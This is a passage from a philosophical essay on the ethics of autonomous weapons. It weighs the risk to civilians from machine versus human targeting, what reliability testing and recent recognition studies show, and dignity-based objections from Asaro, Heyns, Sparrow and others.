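| Pick-up drivers | 4,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 200 | 20 |
| Other civilians | 96,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 96 | 1 in 2,000 | 48 |
| Everyone | 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | about 1 in 1,470 on average | 68 |

The weapon would save 32 lives and lower the average risk from r1 to r2. But it would raise the drivers' risk fivefold so that everyone else's can fall, and a driver therefore has no reason of their own to accept it. It has the same structure as Lenman's policy F, which Simpson and Müller reject, rather than policy G, in which nobody's risk goes up.

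The Precaution Thesis therefore requires r2 to be lower than r1 for each group of civilians, not just for the population as a whole. Simpson and Müller do not say how small these groups should be. Almost any change in tactics will put someone in more danger, if only because the fighting moves to another street, so a rule that nobody's risk may rise would forbid nearly all such changes. A reasonable rule might cover every group that planners could identify in advance, which would certainly include pick-up drivers. B could then satisfy the rule by having the weapon attack only trucks that are firing, though the weapon would miss more of the enemy.

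### Whether machines can recognise a legitimate target

Simpson and Müller leave the estimate of r2 to scientists, and cite Arkin and the roboticist Noel Sharkey as examples of opposite views. Arkin expects machines to do better than soldiers because they can have better sensors, combine information faster and act without fear or anger. An army can also design a robot to take risks that it would not ask of a soldier, such as waiting longer to be sure of a target, but remotely piloted weapons share that advantage. Arkin's evidence about the attitudes and behaviour of American soldiers in Iraq shows room for improvement, but it does not show that machines would do better.

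Sharkey argued that autonomous weapons would not be safer, and Sparrow largely agrees with him about crowded places. In a crowd, a machine must tell a rifle from a metal tube or a folded umbrella while both the machine and the people are moving. Recognising a weapon is also not enough to identify a target, because in many parts of the world men carry weapons as a matter of honour, and a tank may be a decommissioned one in a playground.

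Combatants are not always legitimate targets either. The laws of war protect soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. An army could teach a machine to recognise a white flag, or have soldiers carry a beacon that signals surrender. But Sparrow points out that a badly wounded soldier, alone and perhaps unconscious, may have had no chance to surrender, and can look much like one lying in ambush. People can often tell the two apart from context, but in 2016 Sparrow found it hard to imagine a computer doing so without human-level general intelligence. Finding out whether today's systems can do it would require testing.

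### How much testing would be enough

Suppose a weapon picks the wrong target with probability *p* each time it attacks. The chance that it makes no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1%, this chance first drops below 5% at 299 trials, so testers need about 300 error-free trials to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. That rate is roughly the level of Simpson and Müller's illustrative one non-combatant for every 100 combatants. If one error occurs, testers need about 470 trials. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, they need about 3,000 error-free trials.

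An army could run 300 trials, but the calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the cases the weapon will meet in use. Three hundred pictures of the same tank on the same afternoon are closer to one trial than to 300. Every copy of a weapon may run the same software, so if one copy makes a mistake, the others will probably repeat it. Testers would need about 15,000 trials to get separate results for ten kinds of terrain in five kinds of weather, and they might have to start again after a software update.

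The enemy also changes the conditions on purpose. Soldiers will disguise their vehicles, as Simpson and Müller concede, whereas patients in a drug trial do not try to make the drug fail. An error rate measured before a war may therefore be out of date within weeks.

*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, an article in a military ethics journal, argues that it is a mistake to look for a single reliability figure for a weapon. A rifle, for example, jams more often in a sandy desert than in a temperate forest, and less often if a trained marine keeps it clean. Reliability depends on the weapon, the task and the user together. A missile that homes in on the strongest radio signal may work as designed and still destroy a civilian transmitter if someone negligently fires it where civilians are broadcasting. The article concludes that the right comparison is between people using autonomous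 weapons and people using conventional ones.

This supports Simpson and Müller's definition of r2 as the risk from a whole force, not from a machine alone. But it makes licensing harder, because the same weapon could be safer than soldiers when used by one army and more dangerous when used by another. A licence would have to cover the crew's training as well as the machine.

### What recent tests of target recognition found

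Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, studied software that identifies vehicles in radar images. On MSTAR, a set of images of ten military vehicles that researchers have used for more than 25 years, the software was right 99.1% of the time. Shaya then blanked out the middle of every image, where the vehicle was, and retrained and retested the software. It was still right 73.3% of the time, when guessing would have given 10%. Much of the software's original accuracy could therefore have come from the ground around the vehicle, so its accuracy could fall when the surroundings change.

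Shaya also used a newer, larger set of images showing 40 types of civilian vehicle in several places. Software trained on images of sandstone and bare soil scenes scored 96.8% on new images of those places, but only 22.8% on factory, urban and woodland scenes. Its score on those unfamiliar scenes rose to 30.8% when the images showed only the vehicle, so the background had caused some of the errors. Accuracy also depended on the radar's angle. With the amount of training data held constant, it averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees from the test angle, and 26% when it was 45 degrees away.

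The drop from 96.8% to 22.8% matters for licensing because a test in familiar places would not have revealed it. It does not mean that a weapon would mistake three cars in four for tanks, since naming one of 40 civilian models is much harder than telling a tank from a car.

Another of Shaya's results bears more directly on civilians. When the software had training images from the test angle for all but a few types of vehicle, it usually mistook those few for the others. A weapon with thorough training images of military vehicles but patchy ones of local farm trucks might likewise mistake a farm truck for a military vehicle.

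In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO tested a general-purpose image model on 289 pictures of vehicles from three public videos of the war in Ukraine. The model had to sort the vehicles into classes such as armoured personnel carriers and military trucks. It was right 81% of the time on one video, 88% on another and 45% on the third. They had not trained it for the task, so a purpose-built system would probably do better. TNO colleagues had already warned, in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025), that models of this family learn mainly from high-quality internet pictures rather than pictures of vehicles half hidden by smoke or rain.

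Counting trials can also mislead. The nearly 300 Ukrainian pictures come from only three videos, and accuracy on one video was a poor guide to accuracy on another. Alblas and colleagues say that testers cannot try every possible input, so the team is looking for ways to find the conditions in which a model fails.

### What records from real wars can show

Tests of a weapon can at best establish r2. Whether r2 is lower than r1 also depends on how many civilians human soldiers kill, which nobody knows well. Comparing the two risks also requires deciding which deaths to count. Simpson and Müller define both as risks of unjust death, but on their account a death from a permissible malfunction is not unjust. If r2 left out those deaths, it would be lower than r1 partly because the weapon had already been judged permissible. It would be better to count every civilian killed in both r1 and r2.

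Armies and survivors often disagree about that number. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes an American attack in Syria in 2019. Software from Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding targets with AI, detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and a commander called in a strike. It killed two men, and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. Barakat said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

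Shabibi also examined American strikes in Somalia, where the military introduced Maven in December 2017. Civilian harm rose, and he found no evidence that the software had reduced it. His findings do not measure r2, because people still approved the attacks. They also do not show that Maven caused the increase, since the number of strikes and the rules for them may also have changed. Outsiders cannot separate these causes while the military keeps secret which strikes used the software.

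A more recent case involved a weapon that apparently chose its own target. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which summarises reporting by The New York Times, says that the drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 and killed three people. One attack cannot establish how often such drones kill civilians, and Russia has not said how many it has flown. It is also unclear whether the software made a mistake or the operators committed a crime by sending the drone to a place where they expected it to kill civilians.

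### Where the comparison is easiest

Sparrow does not think these difficulties rule out autonomous weapons everywhere. Anti-submarine warfare involves few civilians, and aircraft, tanks and self-propelled artillery are relatively easy to tell from civilian vehicles by their shape, heat or radar signature. Warships are somewhat harder to tell from merchant ships. He accepts that an autonomous weapon might be more reliable than people if an army also confines it to a limited area. Ramos, who opposes autonomous weapons in close combat on the ground, likewise thinks they may work at high altitude and on the open ocean.

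This is close to Simpson and Müller's own list of clear cases. The risk to civilians is also easier to measure there, because it depends less on how well the software recognises them than on whether any are present, which an army can often check. But a crippled warship may look the same on radar as one that can still fight. Far out at sea, the people an autonomous weapon is most likely to kill wrongly may be enemy sailors who can no longer defend themselves. Because r1 and r2 measure only the risk to non-combatants, they would leave out these deaths unless regulators counted them as well.

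## Whether being killed by a machine is a wrong in itself

Several critics would forbid even an autonomous weapon that never attacked a civilian. The civilians' risk from such a weapon, r2, would be zero, and it would meet both of Simpson and Müller's conditions. These critics make the dignity objection, that a machine's decision to kill wrongs the person killed, however accurate the machine is. The objection is not about risk, so better software would not resolve it. The critics also object on behalf of enemy soldiers, whom the risk comparison leaves out because Simpson and Müller assume that combatants have no complaint against being killed.

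### Judgement that nobody may delegate

Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, published an article on banning autonomous weapons in 2012, three years before Simpson and Müller's paper appeared. He argued that the laws of war already require human judgement, because nobody can decide mechanically whether an attack is necessary or proportionate. He concluded that people and states have a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force unless a human has judged, in each case, that the force is legal and morally legitimate.

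Asaro compares this to due process in law. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins quote his view that due process includes a right to question the rules and to make "an appeal to informed human rationality and understanding". A machine can apply a rule but cannot consider an argument that the rule does not fit the case.

The comparison suits an arrest better than a battle, because a soldier in a trench cannot appeal to a gunner ten miles away. Asaro could reply that the gunner's officer has at least judged that this attack is justified. But in Simpson and Müller's case a human also makes a judgement, since a commander decides where and when to use the weapon. A commander who sends a weapon to destroy any tank that crosses a border tonight has judged that such tanks are legitimate targets, but has not judged each particular tank. Asaro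 has to show that a human judgement about the particular tank is morally necessary even when the commander's general judgement is reliable.

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer, argued in a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council that machines should not have the power of life and death over people because they have neither morality nor mortality. He wrote the report as special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, before Simpson and Müller made their case, and asked countries to suspend work on autonomous weapons. Even supposing that the weapons might obey the law and save lives on average, he asked whether it was still wrong to let them decide whom to kill. In a 2017 article on the right to a dignified life, he argued that a machine's decision to kill denies its target's dignity by treating a person as an object.

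Other writers find the appeal to dignity too vague. In a 2019 article on killer robots and human dignity, Amanda Sharkey accepts that autonomous weapons offend against dignity in several senses, but points out that other weapons do too. Burning to death after a human pilot drops a bomb is hardly more dignified than being shot by a robot. Sharkey advises opponents of autonomous weapons not to rely on dignity alone.

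Heyns can answer that his objection is to how the decision is made, not to how the victim dies. Before the pilot's bomb fell, someone could have thought about the people below and decided against dropping it. This clarifies the objection but doesn't explain why the victim is owed that possibility when the decision would have been the same.

### Violence aimed at a person

Sparrow looks for that explanation in Thomas Nagel's 1972 essay "War and Massacre". Nagel held that some acts are forbidden in war whatever good they would do. He wrote that anything one person intentionally does to another "must be aimed at him as a subject", and that the other person should be able to recognise himself as its object. An attack on a soldier can meet this requirement because it responds to the threat he poses, but an attack on his family to weaken his army cannot.

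According to Sparrow, an attacker who asks whether someone is a combatant acknowledges that this person might have a right not to be attacked. This acknowledgement is a minimal form of respect between two people, and it can survive even in war. When a machine selects the target, nobody has asked whether that person is a combatant.

Sparrow sees a problem with this argument because it treats the robot as the killer. If the robot is only a tool, the relationship that matters is between the officer who launches it and the people who die. The officer does not know who they will be, but neither does an officer who lays a landmine or fires a cruise missile at map coordinates 1,000 kilometres away. Sparrow concedes that some of the autonomous weapons then under development would probably have no agency and would only carry out their users' intentions.

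In his second argument, Sparrow accepts that the robot is a tool and considers what an army expresses by using it. Mutilating a dead soldier does not hurt him, but it is a war crime because it shows contempt for his humanity. Societies differ over what counts as mutilation, but the duty to respect the dead varies much less. Sparrow thinks that sending a robot to kill people now expresses a similar contempt. He thinks this is true even if a helicopter crew could fire the same missile, because the officer has chosen to kill with the whole robot, not just the missile.

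Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves replied in 2016 that autonomous weapons are no less respectful than the weapons armies already accept. They added that an autonomous weapon could show more respect than its alternatives if it spared civilians, since Nagel condemned attacking an army through its civilians. According to Skerker and colleagues, Sparrow answered that Jenkins and Purves considered only the people the weapon spares. He said some weapons are evil in themselves because they fail to acknowledge their targets' humanity and make war more horrible.

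Jenkins and Purves, writing with Michael Skerker, object that people condemn poison gas and napalm because these cause gratuitous suffering, which a robot's bullet need not do. This weakens Sparrow's comparison with other forbidden weapons, but it does not affect his example of the corpse. Mutilating the dead is wrong even though it causes no suffering, so cruelty cannot be the only thing that makes an act of war disrespectful.

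### Whether people will get used to it

Simpson and Müller take the horror of being killed by a robot seriously. Some people would rather pay more for a product than pay a lower price that includes a tax, and people might likewise prefer a higher risk of death from humans to a lower one from machines. They suggest that the feeling may be very old, borrowing Barbara Ehrenreich's speculation that the culture of war grew from our ancestors' fear of being eaten by animals. A robot that hunts people might revive that fear.

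They accept that if the aversion were strong and lasting, giving up the weapons might be in everyone's interest. Such an aversion might also justify a strict tolerance level, because people would feel a robot's mistakes as a far greater injustice than a soldier's. But they expect the aversion to fade, because new technologies often seem sinister until people use them every day. Their example is the self-checkout till, which shoppers at first avoided.

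Their reply about disrespect is similar. Nagel himself noted in a footnote that a punch in the mouth is an insult as well as an injury "in our culture", so convention helps determine what is disrespectful. Artillery kills many people at a distance, and only someone nostalgic for chivalry now thinks it less respectful than fighting face to face. Simpson and Müller see no reason in principle why attitudes to killing by robots should not change in the same way.

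Sparrow relies on the same footnote. He grants that revulsion may fade if the campaign for a ban fails, as revulsion at artillery and submarines did, and that his argument would then no longer apply. But he guesses that outrage will grow, because people will want to keep a line between themselves and machines. In the meantime he wants a treaty to turn the present revulsion into law, as campaigners achieved with chemical weapons and cluster munitions. He sees no need to wait and find out how well the weapons perform, because he objects to using them at all.

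The two sides agree about the role of convention but disagree about what to do while the current one lasts. Sparrow has a point that Simpson and Müller do not answer. A punch in the mouth is an insult today even if nobody will mind it in fifty years, and killing a soldier with a robot before attitudes change would be an insult for the same reason. The comparison with self-checkouts is also weak, because shoppers choose to use them and benefit from them. The owners of military robots may get used to them without the people they target doing so.

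But a convention that may disappear is a weak reason to give up a weapon that would save many civilians. If soldiers would kill 100 civilians and robots would kill 60, Sparrow has to defend letting 40 more civilians die to spare enemy soldiers an insult. His argument is much easier to accept at sea, where there are few civilians, but the weapon is also least controversial there.

### What surveys have found

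Sparrow's evidence of revulsion was a 2013 survey of Americans by the political scientist Charli Carpenter. Later polls found the same hostility in more countries. In an Ipsos poll conducted for opponents of the weapons and published in 2021, 61% of respondents across 28 countries opposed their use and 21% supported it. About two-thirds of those opposed said that machines should not be allowed to kill.

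Answers to a general question may not show what people would accept in a particular war. Michael Horowitz tested this in two experiments on the American public, published in 2016. People became more supportive of developing autonomous weapons when they heard that other countries or armed groups might do so, and much more supportive of using them when this would protect American troops.

A later experiment by Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka compared reasons for opposing autonomous weapons. In a large sample of Americans, support depended heavily on whether people thought the weapons would make more mistakes than systems under human control. The researchers found only limited evidence that people who worried about dignity were more likely to oppose the weapons.

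This is awkward for Sparrow, who wrote that the "most plausible interpretation" of public hostility is that people think killing by robot is disrespectful. If many people mainly fear mistakes, a low enough r2 would reassure them, and the convention he wants to make law may be weaker than the headline figures suggest. The Ipsos answers support him, but people who have already said they oppose a weapon may readily agree with any respectable reason for opposing it.

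### What soldiers give up to one another

Skerker and colleagues look for an objection that does not depend on public opinion. Like Simpson and Müller, whom they do not discuss, they start from the convention that soldiers on both sides may kill each other, and they ask what makes this permissible.

Skerker and colleagues' answer starts with institutions that protect people's rights, such as the police. They argue that everyone has a duty to support such institutions, including those of other countries. A tourist must therefore obey foreign police who are doing their job properly, and they do not wrong her by lawfully detaining her. Armies protect people too, so soldiers give up their right not to be targeted by enemy soldiers who follow the rules of war. The enemy's soldiers do the same in return, so each army can defend its country without wronging the soldiers it attacks. No soldier signs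 such an agreement, but Skerker and colleagues present it as a model of what soldiers accept when they enlist.

The agreement does not let anyone kill a soldier wantonly or with needless suffering, or let ordinary civilians kill soldiers who are following the rules. Its permissions also cannot be passed to something incapable of having duties. A client who shows her tax accountant confidential papers has not allowed him to send them to another firm, and an executive cannot hand a negotiation over to his seven-year-old daughter. In the same way, an officer may target enemy soldiers but may not pass that permission to a machine.

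Skerker and colleagues argue that a sophisticated weapon might follow every rule of war and still be unable to have duties, because it would not understand why the rules matter. People learn the value of a life by caring about their own. They know they will die, and they have plans that can fail, so they can see what another person stands to lose. Skerker and colleagues doubt that a machine could feel anything, and they rank it below a sociopath, who at least values his own life.

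Skerker and colleagues argue that a soldier must have this capacity but need not use it on a particular occasion. A missile officer on a submarine never sees the people he kills, but he can understand what he is doing to them and knows that their side could do it to him. Skerker and colleagues use this point to distinguish autonomous weapons from accepted long-range ones, a distinction that Jenkins and Purves had earlier called illusory. Skerker and colleagues also extend the argument to civilians, who they say accept the risk of proportionate attacks only from people capable of reluctance about killing them.

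If this is right, the premise that combatants have no complaint is false for autonomous weapons, even on the conventional view that Simpson and Müller adopt. A wounded soldier could reasonably resent an officer who sent a robot to shoot him, even though he could not reasonably resent an enemy soldier for shooting him.

The theory faces a dilemma. If the weapon cannot follow the rules of war, it is a mere tool and the officer does the killing. If it can follow them, it seems to be a moral agent, and soldiers could give up their rights to it. Skerker and colleagues reply to the second half of the dilemma by separating three kinds of mistake. A soldier may misread the facts, such as by taking a camera for a gun. He may know what to do but react too slowly, or he may know all the facts and still make the wrong moral choice. A machine could perform better than soldiers overall by avoiding the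 first two kinds of mistake, without being a moral agent.

They concede the first half, so their objection does not apply to simple weapons. Strangely, this means that a crude weapon that cannot recognise surrender would be a legitimate means of killing, while one that reliably spared surrendering soldiers would wrong everyone it attacked. The crude weapon would probably be illegal for other reasons, but a soldier choosing which of the two to face would surely choose the one that could recognise his surrender.

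The soldier's preference matters because the agreement is supposed to benefit soldiers on both sides. Skerker and colleagues would say that no preference can give permission to something that cannot have duties. But a soldier might instead permit the enemy officer to use whichever lawful weapon selects targets most carefully. They rule this out because, they argue, the weapon does the targeting, not the officer.

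Michael Robillard denies this, arguing that the machine makes no decisions and only carries out conditional instructions that its designers wrote in advance, so the designers are responsible. Skerker and colleagues answer that soldiers have a reciprocal relationship with the people who use weapons, not those who design them. Otherwise, they argue, an enemy could lawfully kill an elderly engineer for a design he worked on 30 years earlier. They seem right about designers, but their answer does not rule out that the officer is the one who kills. Sparrow's first argument has the same problem.

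Skerker and colleagues do not claim that their objection outweighs the lives a weapon might save, and one of them admits he would find death by robot no worse than death by terrorist. Simpson and Müller could therefore accept that soldiers have a complaint but argue that an army may sometimes override it. Killing by robot would then infringe the soldiers' rights without violating them. Simpson and Müller would still have to make that argument, and comparing the risks to civilians would not be enough.

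### Whether human soldiers fit the description

In a 2023 article on the concept of "the human" in the debate, Kevin Jon Heller, a scholar of international law, attacks a premise common to many of these objections. He argues that critics compare autonomous weapons with an imaginary soldier who sees clearly, reasons well and controls his anger. Decades of psychological research show that real people under fire are subject to bias, fear and exhaustion. Heller concludes that it makes little sense to reject a machine for lacking human qualities that soldiers often fail to show.

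In a firefight, a soldier may shoot within a second at a shape he has barely seen. This is most damaging to Heyns, who wants a human to deliberate before each killing. It is less damaging to Skerker and colleagues, who require only that soldiers be capable of moral understanding.

Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic answered Heller in 2025, criticising his "technophilic" reasoning. Their earlier *Crimes of Dispassion* explains why they do not regard a machine's lack of emotion as an advantage. They compare autonomous weapons with past systematic killing, much of which people carried out calmly and by procedure. They argue that such systems encourage those who run them to think less of the people they kill and to stop exercising their own conscience. They cite the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who feared organisations that use people as "cogs and levers and rods".

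Heller describes soldiers who commit crimes out of anger or fear, which a machine would not feel. Renic and Schwarz worry about crimes committed without emotion, which a machine could make easier. Both dangers are real, and which is greater probably depends on the army. A disciplined force with independent courts has more to gain from removing panic than does a government that wants to kill a population and needs people willing to do it.

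### Machines that hunt machines

Sparrow has since returned to his argument in *Robots and Respect Revisited*, which widens the subject from autonomous weapon systems to autonomous military operations. The essay appears to belong to a series for which Ethics & International Affairs (2026) asked the people who wrote its most cited articles to revisit them. The wider subject matters for the dignity objection because a human could fire every weapon in an operation after software had made most of the decisions about whom to attack.

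In Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), an interview from September, Sparrow says it is hard to be too worried about an anti-tank mine that can distinguish a tractor from an armoured vehicle. He finds it easier to see something wrong with a system like Anthropic's Claude choosing targets. He also doubts that the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia was fully autonomous, because people had chosen the petrol station and decided that the drone would attack gas tanks.

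Moffett (2026) reports in *Faster, not wiser* that the drone was looking for fuel canisters and miscalculated its path. He thinks treating all fuel canisters as targets was probably a war crime. But the drone did not select the people it killed, so their deaths illustrate the risk that Simpson and Müller discuss more clearly than the wrong that Heyns describes. The United Nations and the Red Cross, in a warning Moffett quotes, were concerned instead with "the autonomous targeting of humans".

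Most of Simpson and Müller's examples are weapons that search for tanks, guns or aircraft. Such a weapon kills the crew without judging anything about them as people. On Skerker and colleagues' account, a weapon this simple is a tool, and a tank's crew have no more complaint than if they had driven over a mine. Asaro would still object, because no human has judged that particular attack.
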